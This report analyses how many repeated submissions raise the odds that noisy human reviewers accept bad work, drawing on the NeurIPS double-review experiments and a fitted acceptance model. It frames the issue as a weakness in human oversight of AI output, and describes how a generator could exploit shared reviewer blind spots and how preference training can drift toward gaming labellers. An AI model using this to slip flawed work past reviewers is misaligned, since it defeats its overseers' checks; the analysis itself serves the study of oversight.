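# How submitting many attempts exploits noisy human reviewers of AI output

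## What repeated submission is and why noise makes it pay

Repeated submission means giving a reviewer many attempts when only one needs to be accepted. It works because reviewers are inconsistent, and may reject a manuscript or code change on one occasion but accept it on another. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting any bad attempt. With ten independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted rises to 65%, even though the reviewer's error rate and the quality of the work haven't changed.

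Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so all ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the remaining 0.65 is the chance of at least one acceptance. In general, if every attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of bad work, seven bad attempts give better than even odds that at least one is approved, and 22 give more than 90%. A reviewer who wrongly approves only 1% will still approve at least one of a hundred bad attempts 63% of the time.

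Authors and grant applicants knew long before AI that repeated submission improves the odds of acceptance when review is noisy. But AI systems can produce almost any number of attempts, while people still make many of the decisions about what to accept.

### The basic terms

The generator is whoever or whatever produces the work, here usually an AI system or a person using one. The evaluator is the person, panel or procedure that accepts or rejects it. An attempt is one submission to an evaluator, and n is the number of attempts.

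Two rates describe an evaluator's performance on a single review. The true acceptance rate, T, is the chance of accepting work that deserves acceptance. The false acceptance rate, F, is the chance of accepting work that does not. People who rely on the result usually also care about precision, the share of accepted work that deserved acceptance.

Precision depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator passes 60% of good attempts (T = 60%) and 10% of bad ones (F = 10%), and one in five of the generator's attempts is good. Out of 100 attempts, 12 good ones and 8 bad ones pass, so precision is 60%. If only one attempt in twenty is good, the same evaluator passes 3 good attempts for every 9.5 bad ones, and precision drops to 24%.

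Resubmitting work isn't inherently dishonest. With T at 60%, four in ten good pieces of work fail their first review, and a second try is the obvious remedy, but it also gives bad work another chance to pass.

### Three strategies that people confuse

In repeated submission proper, the generator submits several attempts, one after another or all at once, and needs only one to be accepted. The evaluator judges each attempt separately and never compares them. For example, an author might submit a rejected paper unchanged to the next conference.

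In best-of-n selection, the evaluator scores n candidates and keeps only the one with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes the usual form in AI systems, where a checking model scores each candidate solution and the system returns the answer from the top-scoring one. Because one candidate is always selected, the acceptance rate is less informative than which kind of candidate tends to win. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compares two selection rules for automated checkers. If the system picks at random among accepted candidates, success depends on the checker's average precision over everything it accepts. If the system picks the top score, success depends more and more on precision at the very top of the scale as n grows. Either precision can be higher, so a checker may be decent on average but wrong about the items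 it scores highest.

In private selection, the generator produces many candidates, ranks them itself and submits only those it predicts will pass. The evaluator sees one attempt and doesn't know how many drafts preceded it. This can benefit everyone. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, models authors who have more manuscripts than they are allowed to submit. If manuscript values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random manuscript is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of ten is worth about 0.91.

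Authors don't need to know their true odds for this to work, because even a wildly overconfident author can rank two drafts correctly. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance and the actual rate was about 25%. But the model assumes that the drafts most rewarding to the author are also the most valuable. A generator that ranks drafts by what it has learned reviewers approve of could leave the evaluator worse off.

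### Fresh noise and persistent error

How much any of these strategies gains depends on what causes an evaluator's mistakes. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as variability in judgements that should be identical, and divide it into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

Level noise is the difference between harsh and lenient judges. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) calculates it by averaging each judge's judgements across all cases, then taking the standard deviation of those averages. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when one reviewer is hard on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the same person judging the same thing differently at another time. The Conversation's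 interview with Kahneman gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another.

Repeated submission exploits fresh noise, the part of the noise that changes between attempts. If the same person reviews every attempt, only occasion noise is fresh, because the reviewer's leniency and soft spots for certain kinds of argument stay the same. If every attempt goes to a new reviewer, level and pattern noise are fresh too, because leniency and taste now vary between attempts. The same people can therefore be much easier to beat when attempts rotate among them than when one of them reviews every attempt.

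A persistent error is a mistake that an evaluator repeats whenever the same kind of flaw appears. Some persistent errors come from a single reviewer's stable quirks, and rotating reviewers deals with those. Rotation can't remove a blind spot that all the reviewers share, which Kahneman and his co-authors would call bias rather than noise.

Fresh noise and persistent errors have different effects on repeated submission, even when two evaluators have the same false acceptance rate of 10%. Suppose the first evaluator's errors are all fresh noise, so any flawed paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each review. A flawed paper submitted ten times then has a 65% chance of getting in. Now suppose the second evaluator's errors are all persistent, so it always misses one kind of flaw in ten and always catches the other nine. Resubmitting the same flawed paper gets the same result every time, so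 its chance of getting in stays at 10%. But if someone submits ten papers with unrelated flaws, the chance that at least one gets in is again 65%.

A generator can therefore exploit fresh noise by simply resubmitting, but to exploit persistent error it has to vary its attempts. An acceptance that came from fresh noise was luck, and the next bad attempt again has a 10% chance of passing. An acceptance that came from a persistent error can be far more useful, because a generator that works out why it succeeded can use the same flaw again and expect it to pass.

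Real evaluators fall somewhere in between. Iyengar gives each candidate its own fixed chance of acceptance and lets that chance vary from candidate to candidate. The more it varies, the more likely a second verdict is to match the first. For example, suppose the chances average 10%, with most close to zero and a few close to one (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9). Submitting the same bad candidate ten times then gets it accepted at least once about 26% of the time. Each rejection also makes it more likely that the candidate's chance is low. After nine rejections, the tenth attempt has only a 1% chance of acceptance, compared with 10% if the noise were entirely fresh each time.

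The simple formula can therefore be badly wrong when chances differ between cases. Iyengar gives an example from generating answers, where the question is whether any of several answers is correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older language model, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. With that average, the formula predicts that ten tries will solve 96% of problems. The solve rates measured on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

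Shared blind spots are common too, at least among automated evaluators. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Another judge would usually have made the same mistake on those answers. These figures don't show whether human reviewers share blind spots to that extent.

There is better evidence on the total amount of noise in human reviews than on its parts. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated that differences between the applications accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in single reviewers' scores, depending on the funder. The rest came from the reviewers and the circumstances. Raising that share to 75%, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application.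 Similarly, Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that about a quarter of a staff performance rating reflects performance.

The Norwegian figures combine level, pattern and occasion noise, so they are a fair guide to the noise a generator faces when each attempt goes to a new reviewer, but not when the same person reviews every attempt. They also come from grant applications, which may be harder to judge than, say, a bug fix.

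Repeated submission benefits mainly from fresh noise. Private selection can use only what is predictable, which means real quality and persistent error, so it gains nothing from fresh noise. Best-of-n selection benefits from all three, since the candidate with the top score is likely to be both better and luckier than average. If a quarter of the variance in scores reflects the quality of the work, and both quality and luck follow a bell curve, then on average only a quarter of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from better work.

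### Why attempts are cheap and reviews are not

Code is probably where people now judge the most AI output. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Volume is close to the right measure of the burden on reviewers, though. The company writes that producing work now "costs almost nothing in human time" and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

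Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports customers saying that many proposed changes get a skim rather than a close read. It announces a team of AI agents that read each change before a person does, though a person still decides whether to approve it. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but that would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. If most reviewers approve short, harmless-looking changes without reading them closely, that is a persistent error, and a generator could find it just by producing enough short changes.

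Research papers, including mathematical proofs, have the longest record. A fluent and well-organised manuscript used to be some evidence of the effort behind it. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that AI has broken that link because polish no longer takes effort. AI-written manuscripts can also be good enough to pass review. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites AI Scientist-v2, an autonomous system whose developers report that one of its manuscripts scored above the average human acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

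People also act as evaluators in preference labelling, where they compare two outputs from a model and mark the better one. Developers then train the model towards the preferred outputs. This training favours whatever labellers approve of, so gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Labels are noisy even on tasks simpler than preference labelling. Kejriwal and colleagues audited people who answered commonsense questions for AI tests and found that noise in the labels could shift ChatGPT's estimated score by more than 4%.

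In all these settings, producing a submission costs much less than reviewing it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it stays high because verification takes human time. Their argument is theoretical, but data from peer review give it some support. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites figures from a large manuscript submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Each review has therefore become harder to get, though Achim points out that total reviewing may not have shrunk, because the pool of reviewers may have grown.

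An extra attempt is worth making whenever its chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of being accepted, exceeds the value of the time and money spent on it. For most people, a 10% chance of fooling a reviewer didn't justify spending a year on a paper, but if an attempt takes almost no time or money, almost any false acceptance rate above zero justifies it. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman argues that noisier peer review gives people a stronger incentive to submit sloppy papers "because you might get lucky". The extra papers then strain the reviewers further, which adds more noise.

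How fast a human check weakens as n grows depends on how much of the reviewers' error is fresh each time and how much persists. The earlier evaluator with T = 60% and F = 10% is six times as likely to accept a good piece of work as a bad one on a single review. If all the noise is fresh, ten tries raise the chance of acceptance to nearly 100% for the good work and 65% for the bad, so the advantage shrinks from sixfold to about one and a half times. If all the errors persist, resubmitting the same work leaves the advantage at sixfold. Only repeated reviews of the same work can show where human reviewers fall between those extremes. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has run such a test, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance that a rejected paper would pass a second, independent review at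 14.9%.

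## What happened when conferences reviewed the same papers twice

The 14.9% figure comes from the 2021 experiment, the larger of two in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees that worked separately. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 and on 203 of 882 in 2021. Each paper got a second attempt without changes, which authors normally wait months for. In 2021 a single committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, but 34.2% were accepted by at least one of the two.

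### How the experiments worked

Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly into two groups. They divided the area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, by hand so that each group covered the same range of expertise. Authors had to write a separate reply to each set of reviews. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

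By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more random. To test this, Beygelzimer and colleagues duplicated a random tenth of the papers. They gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between the two copies. Nobody on the committees knew about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs, though not the reviewers, had known which papers were duplicates.

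In both years the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate of one committee | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Share of papers that at least one committee accepted | 39.2% | 34.2% |
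| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Chance that a rejected paper passes the other committee | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

Disagreement on 23.0% of papers is more substantial than it may sound, because committees that reject most papers will agree on many rejections by chance. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of papers by its own lottery, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers, the share that would win one lottery and lose the other. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

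The result looks worse when only acceptances are counted. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper, compared with 77.3% expected if both had chosen at random. Huang (2026) warns in *The Review Lottery* that accounts of the 2014 experiment use 50.6% for the opposite measure, the share of acceptances that the other committee upheld.

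Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted disagreement on 25% of papers and Lawrence on 20%, while the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The actual figure, 25.9%, was well within that range. People were upset instead by the implication that a rerun would replace about half the accepted papers, although that figure and the 25.9% come from the same 43 disagreements.

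### What a second attempt was worth

Accepting a paper when either committee approves it is repeated submission with n = 2, so the 2021 experiment measured directly what a second attempt adds. Both committees accepted 99 papers and one committee accepted another 203, so 302 of the 882 papers got at least one acceptance:

(99 + 203) / 882 = 34.2%

A single committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average ((206 + 195) / (2 × 882)). The second attempt raised the acceptance rate by 11.5 percentage points, a relative increase of about half.

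If all the committees' errors had been persistent, the second committee would have repeated every decision and the rate would have stayed at 22.7%. If every paper had instead faced the same 22.7% chance with each committee, the simple formula gives a rate of 1 − (1 − 0.227)², or about 40%. The measured rate is about two thirds of the way from 22.7% to 40%.

A paper has a 22.7% chance of acceptance at the first committee. If that committee rejects it, the unchanged paper has a 14.9% chance at the second. The chance drops because a rejection is some evidence that the paper is weak, but it is still about two thirds of the original chance, the same ratio as before.

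The chairs rejected four of the 302 papers after one committee found a fatal flaw, which lowered the final acceptance rate to 33.8%. The experiment let in 92 papers that a single review would have kept out. Only a tenth of submissions got a second attempt, but these extra papers raised the whole conference's acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%.

These figures probably understate the gain slightly for a generator that never withdraws a submission. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the calculation counts those papers as rejected by both committees. Huang excludes them, which raises the disagreement rate to 26.6% (203 of 764 papers). Without the withdrawn papers, one committee accepts 26.2% of papers, at least one accepts 39.5%, and a paper rejected by one committee has an 18% chance of being accepted by the other. If nobody had withdrawn, that chance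 would probably have been between 14.9% and 18%, because authors mostly withdraw papers with poor reviews.

Authors seem to have understood the value of a second attempt. After the first reviews, the withdrawal rate was 45% higher for papers outside the experiment than for duplicated papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that this was because authors whose papers were duplicated "had two shots at acceptance".

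Two attempts per paper aren't enough to tell how many more papers would be accepted on a third or tenth. The 580 papers rejected both times include some that were unlucky and some that no committee would ever accept, and estimating how many are in each group requires a model.

### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 decisions, the chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and asked what had happened. They got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

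Disagreements over borderline papers are the least worrying. When area chairs entered a recommendation, they could mark it as one that might move up or down. If near misses count as agreement, such as a "reject" paired with an acceptance that could be bumped down, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%, which still leaves a clearer conflict on about one paper in six. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite conclusions.

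Some disagreements arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. In these cases the accepting committee may simply have made a mistake that benefited the authors. We can't tell from the survey how common this was. The four fatal flaws are a minimum, since the chairs reserved that label for things like an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

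A committee can easily miss something that another committee notices. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the reviews of 298 duplicated papers, using a language model to break the reviews into separate claims and match them across committees. Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews, even when loose matches counted. Of the issues raised, 81% came from only one reviewer each.

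A typical paper's two committees, with seven or eight reviewers between them, raised 27 distinct issues. One committee of three or four people found 57% of them on average. Liu and colleagues also estimated how many more issues further reviewers would have raised, using ecologists' method for estimating the number of unseen species. By that estimate, one committee finds about 18% of the total.

Most of these issues are minor, and the conference accepted all 298 papers, so they may have had fewer obvious problems than average. The language model may also have missed some matches. Still, if each committee notices a different subset of a paper's problems, even a careful committee can accept a flawed paper because its members happened to focus on other parts of it.

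Liu and colleagues also found that 18.2% of the reviewers' concrete criticisms were contradicted by the paper under review. They could check only the final versions, so authors may have added some of the material that reviewers had called missing. Claims that both committees made were no more likely to be accurate than claims that only one made. Some of the 203 papers were therefore probably good ones that one committee had misread.

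The committees had particular trouble agreeing on rare problems. In 2021 reviewers could flag a paper for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers, the other flagged 22, and only 3 papers were on both lists. That overlap is much larger than chance would produce, since each set flagged about 2.5% of papers, but a paper flagged by one set still had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

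### Why greater selectivity made decisions more arbitrary

The 2021 data suggest that raising the bar in response to noisy acceptances makes each acceptance depend more on luck. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks (orals) and short presentations (spotlights), and the rest get posters. One set of committees recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or spotlight, the other recommended 25, and 3 papers were on both lists.

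If the conference had accepted only those papers, each committee would have rejected about 89% of the other's choices. With random selection, the figure would have been only slightly higher, at 97%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues point out in their original blog post about the results, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, that more than half of the spotlights chosen by either committee were rejected by the other.

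A second attempt raises the chance of success by a larger proportion when the bar is high. One committee picked a given paper for an oral or spotlight 3.1% of the time, while 5.8% of papers got such a recommendation from at least one committee. The second attempt therefore raised the chance by almost 90%, compared with about 50% for ordinary acceptance. The stricter bar still kept more papers out, since 34.2% were accepted by at least one committee. A generator facing the stricter bar needs more attempts, but each rejection reduces its chance on the next attempt by a smaller proportion.

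Part of the explanation is that papers that pass a very selective review tend to be both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to another committee. Choosing talks may also be more subjective than scoring papers, since the chairs consider things like whether a paper would interest a wide audience. With only three papers in common, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Smaller changes to the acceptance bar show the same pattern. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if the conference had rejected every poster that an area chair had marked as possible to bump down, the acceptance rate would have fallen to 16.0%, and the other committee would have rejected 63.2% of the accepted papers. Raising the acceptance rate to 34.4% would have cut that share to 42.7%, but relative to a lottery, this is no better than the actual results. These figures are approximate because a few of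 the markings were out of date.

Grant reviewers also seem to agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Expertise made no difference. But the reviewers' scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Two reviewers can differ a lot about how bad an application is and still both reject it, so some of the agreement comes from the position of the funding cutoff.

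### What the scores measured

To find out where the 2014 disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of three things: the quality of the paper as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores and estimated the variance of each part:

- shared view of quality: 1.28
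- leniency: 0.24
- personal opinion: 1.27

Differences in reviewers' leniency, which Kahneman calls level noise, were small. After the chairs corrected for them, about half of the remaining variance was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. That half combines what he calls pattern noise and occasion noise, and the model can't separate them.

Cortes and Lawrence note that a shared half fits well with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But their model describes individual reviewers, and averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of the noise. With three reviewers on each committee, the averages should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between individual reviewers. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 or 0.32, depending on whether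 a committee had four reviewers or three.

Huang found a similar gap in a model of reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and suggests that discussion among reviewers causes it. Reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments, and their opinions converge. Some of their agreement comes from how that discussion happened to go, though it looks like a shared perception of quality. A new committee has a different discussion, so this part of the judgment varies randomly each time a paper is resubmitted.

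Discussion did little to bring the two committees closer. In 2021 their average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and at 0.586 afterwards. The second figure is the best available measure of agreement, r, which is the correlation between two independent panels' scores for the same work. An r of 1 would mean no noise. Huang puts the 95% confidence interval for the 2021 figure after discussion at 0.54 to 0.63.

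Agreement between panels doesn't prove that either is right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would be perfectly consistent. So they checked whether reviewers' scores predicted how often a paper was later cited. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they traced, higher-scoring papers got somewhat more citations (a correlation of 0.22).

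They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones. The evidence is suggestive at most, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure attention as well as quality. But the misses were sometimes large, and one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

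Other questions on the review form predicted later citations better than the quality score did. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, perhaps because clear papers are easier both to review and to build on. Answers to a yes-or-no question about potential impact had a correlation of 0.16, even though the two committees agreed less about impact (0.27) than about quality (0.55).

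Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 rejected papers, about a third, were published in other venues. The most common was AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. Some of these papers will have improved in the meantime and some venues have lower standards, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of resubmitting.

Lawrence sees some value in the noise, concluding in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If every committee had the same prejudice against some kind of paper, its authors could never publish it. This is a good argument when the main danger is rejecting good work. It is weaker when the main danger is accepting bad work, because inconsistent errors give a bad paper a new chance of acceptance each time it is resubmitted.

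### How journals and funders compare

Machine learning conferences aren't unusually noisy. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They estimated that differences between the manuscripts accounted for 34% of the variation in individual reviewers' ratings, or 23% under a method that gives large studies more weight. The larger studies tended to find less agreement between reviewers, so small studies may have been more likely to be published if they found high agreement.

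Grant reviewers are no more consistent. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists correlations between individual reviewers of 0.19 to 0.23 in three datasets, though another study found 0.80. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) cites an analysis of 4,000 proposals to the ESRC, Britain's funder of social science, where the correlations were as low as 0.2. In that analysis, a single negative review roughly halved a proposal's chances, even when the other reviews were strong. An applicant rejected because of one negative review therefore has a fair chance of avoiding another with a new set of reviewers.

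These figures describe single reviewers, so they should be compared with the 0.26 to 0.32 that Huang calculated rather than the much higher 0.586 at NeurIPS. Hesselberg and colleagues found that averages over several reviewers had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 at the four Norwegian funders, and the results of both NeurIPS experiments fall within that range.

Reviewers do agree in some settings. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for a large European Union research programme, even before the experts meet to discuss them. Its authors think the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed well about acceptance but not about rejection, which is the reverse of the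 pattern among grant reviewers.

The German study also casts doubt on Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If reviewers give almost every paper the same verdict, chance produces a lot of agreement, so kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely differ. This may make reviewing at some journals look less consistent than it is. The problem doesn't affect the 34.2% figure from NeurIPS, which is a simple percentage of papers.

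*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts a very small but direct test of repeated review, in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the same journals. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. The researchers had replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, so some reviewers may have been reacting to the loss of a prestigious institution.

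### What the experiments don't show

Nobody appears to have run another double-review experiment in 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, Huang described the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of their kind, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, from November 2026, still begins its case for redesigning conference review with them. Recent conference experiments have been about AI assistance. NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to assign volunteer reviewers at random to work with or without a language model, and ICML's *LLM Policy* describes a random split of reviewers between two sets of rules on using AI, but neither experiment has two committees decide on the same paper.

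ICLR came closer to reviewing the same papers twice after someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers. It reset the review scores to what they had been before the authors replied, and gave every paper a new area chair (ICLR, 2026). But each paper got only one final decision, so there is no second one to compare it with.

It is unclear whether review has become noisier since people began using AI to write papers and reviews. Huang tried to estimate the trend from public ICLR scores for 2017 to 2025 by simulating what two committees would have decided. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend. But when Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per committee, it gave 21.9% disagreement, while the actual experiment had found 26.6%. The method seems to miss some of the noise, possibly the part from area chairs.

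The NeurIPS experiments have limitations. In 2021, some authors put much more effort into replying to the committee that seemed more favourable, and for 50 papers they replied only to that one. Only two of those 50 were accepted, so this can't explain much of the disagreement. It may partly explain why committees accepted a smaller share of the duplicated papers (22.7%) than of the others (25.8%). If so, the second attempt would have helped authors more if they had worked equally hard on both replies. The 2014 sample was also small, so Cortes and Lawrence's estimate of the share of acceptances the other committee would have upheld ranges from 38% to 64%.

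A larger difficulty in applying the results to AI output is that a different committee did each review. No experiment showed one panel the same paper twice, so there is no comparable figure for repeated submissions to the same reviewer, such as when one engineer reviews all of an AI system's code. A second attempt would probably add less there, because one reviewer's judgments should vary less than those of different reviewers. The engineer might also remember the previous attempt, which the second NeurIPS committee couldn't do.

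Nobody observed the true quality of the papers either. Some of the rejected papers deserved to get in, so the 14.9% chance of passing after a rejection is not a false acceptance rate. The experiments show that a second attempt increased the number of accepted papers by half, but not how many of the extra papers were bad.

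## How acceptance odds grow with the number of attempts

The odds for more than two attempts have to be modeled, and the estimates in this section are this report's own. At NeurIPS 2021, a single committee accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and 11.2% of papers were accepted by both committees. A model fitted to those figures gives a paper of median quality a 13% chance of acceptance by one committee and a 75% chance of acceptance by at least one of ten.

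### Fitting the model

Let q be the quality of a piece of work, meaning whatever separate panels see in it alike, and let e be the noise in one panel's verdict. Assume that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Work with q = 0 is then the median submission, and work with q = 1 is better than 84% of submissions. A panel's score mixes the two:

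score = √r · q + √(1 − r) · e

The square roots keep the overall spread of scores at 1 and make r equal to the agreement between panels, as defined earlier. The panel accepts the work if the score is above a threshold, t.

Because the scores also follow a standard normal distribution, an acceptance rate of 22.7% puts the bar at t ≈ 0.748. The share of papers that both committees accepted then determines r. That share would be 5.2% (0.227²) if r were 0 and 22.7% if r were 1. The measured share was 11.2%, which implies r ≈ 0.56.

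The fit didn't use the reviewers' scores, but the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, close to the fitted value of 0.56. The 2014 experiment gives a similar match, with r ≈ 0.53 from the decisions and 0.55 from the scores. Decisions may agree slightly less than scores because area chairs add some noise. When Huang added random variation to the area chairs' decisions in a simulation of NeurIPS 2021, disagreement between committees rose from 21.9% to 25.7%.

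With these values, one panel accepts work of quality q with probability

p(q) = Φ(1.128(q − 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Work needs to reach q = 1, the 84th percentile, to have an even chance. Without noise, the conference would accept everything above the 77th percentile, but a paper exactly at that line has only a 39% chance. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a similar model to reviewers' ratings at ICLR 2027 and put the chance for a paper at the line at 41%.

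Other models of this kind give similar results. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* fits one to the 2014 score correlation and estimates that a paper from the bottom half has a 5% chance of acceptance. The fit used here gives 4%. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with normally distributed reviewer noise. A second committee changed 27% of the simulated decisions, compared with 23% at NeurIPS 2021.

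A model of individual reviewers' scores predicts committee decisions less accurately than a model fit to the decisions themselves. When Cortes and Lawrence used their model of individual scores to simulate panels of three reviewers, a second panel accepted about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, compared with about half in the real experiment. Their simulation left out the discussions between reviewers and area chairs. A fit to the committees' final decisions includes any noise those discussions add.

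### The odds for a single piece of work

If the work stays the same and every attempt goes to a new panel, the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n turns the chance on one attempt into these chances of at least one acceptance:

| Quality of the work | 1 attempt | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 62% | 86% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 75th percentile | 36% | 59% | 89% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |
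| Median | 13% | 24% | 50% | 75% | 94% | about 100% |
| 25th percentile | 2.9% | 5.8% | 14% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 40% |

Strong work gets most of its benefit from the first few attempts. For weak work, the odds at first grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so ten attempts give nearly ten times the odds of one. Median work needs 5 attempts for an even chance of acceptance, work at the 25th percentile needs 24, and work at the 10th percentile needs 138.

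With one attempt, work at the 75th percentile is twelve times as likely to be accepted as work at the 25th. With ten attempts each, it is about four times as likely to be accepted at least once, and with a hundred, the two are almost equally likely.

In this model, even the worst work has some chance of acceptance, so the limit is how many times the generator keeps trying. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same situation in theory. It assumes that the conference treats every resubmission as a new paper and that authors know how good their own work is. Authors therefore learn nothing new from a rejection, and if the first attempt was worthwhile, they keep resubmitting until the paper gets in. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the conference's stated bar and the quality of the weakest work that eventually gets in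 the "resubmission gap".

In the fitted model, if a generator keeps submitting any work that has at least a 1% chance of acceptance per attempt, everything above the 14th percentile would eventually get in. A panel without noise would accept only work above the 77th percentile.

### What happens if everyone keeps trying

Now suppose that everyone who submits to the conference tries up to n times, stopping at the first acceptance, and that the bar for acceptance stays the same.

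| Maximum number of attempts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work accepted | 23% | 34% | 51% | 62% |
| Below-median work as a share of accepted work | 9% | 12% | 17% | 24% |

Reviewers accept 95% of above-median work and 30% of below-median work within ten attempts. About a third of the extra acceptances from allowing ten attempts instead of one go to below-median work.

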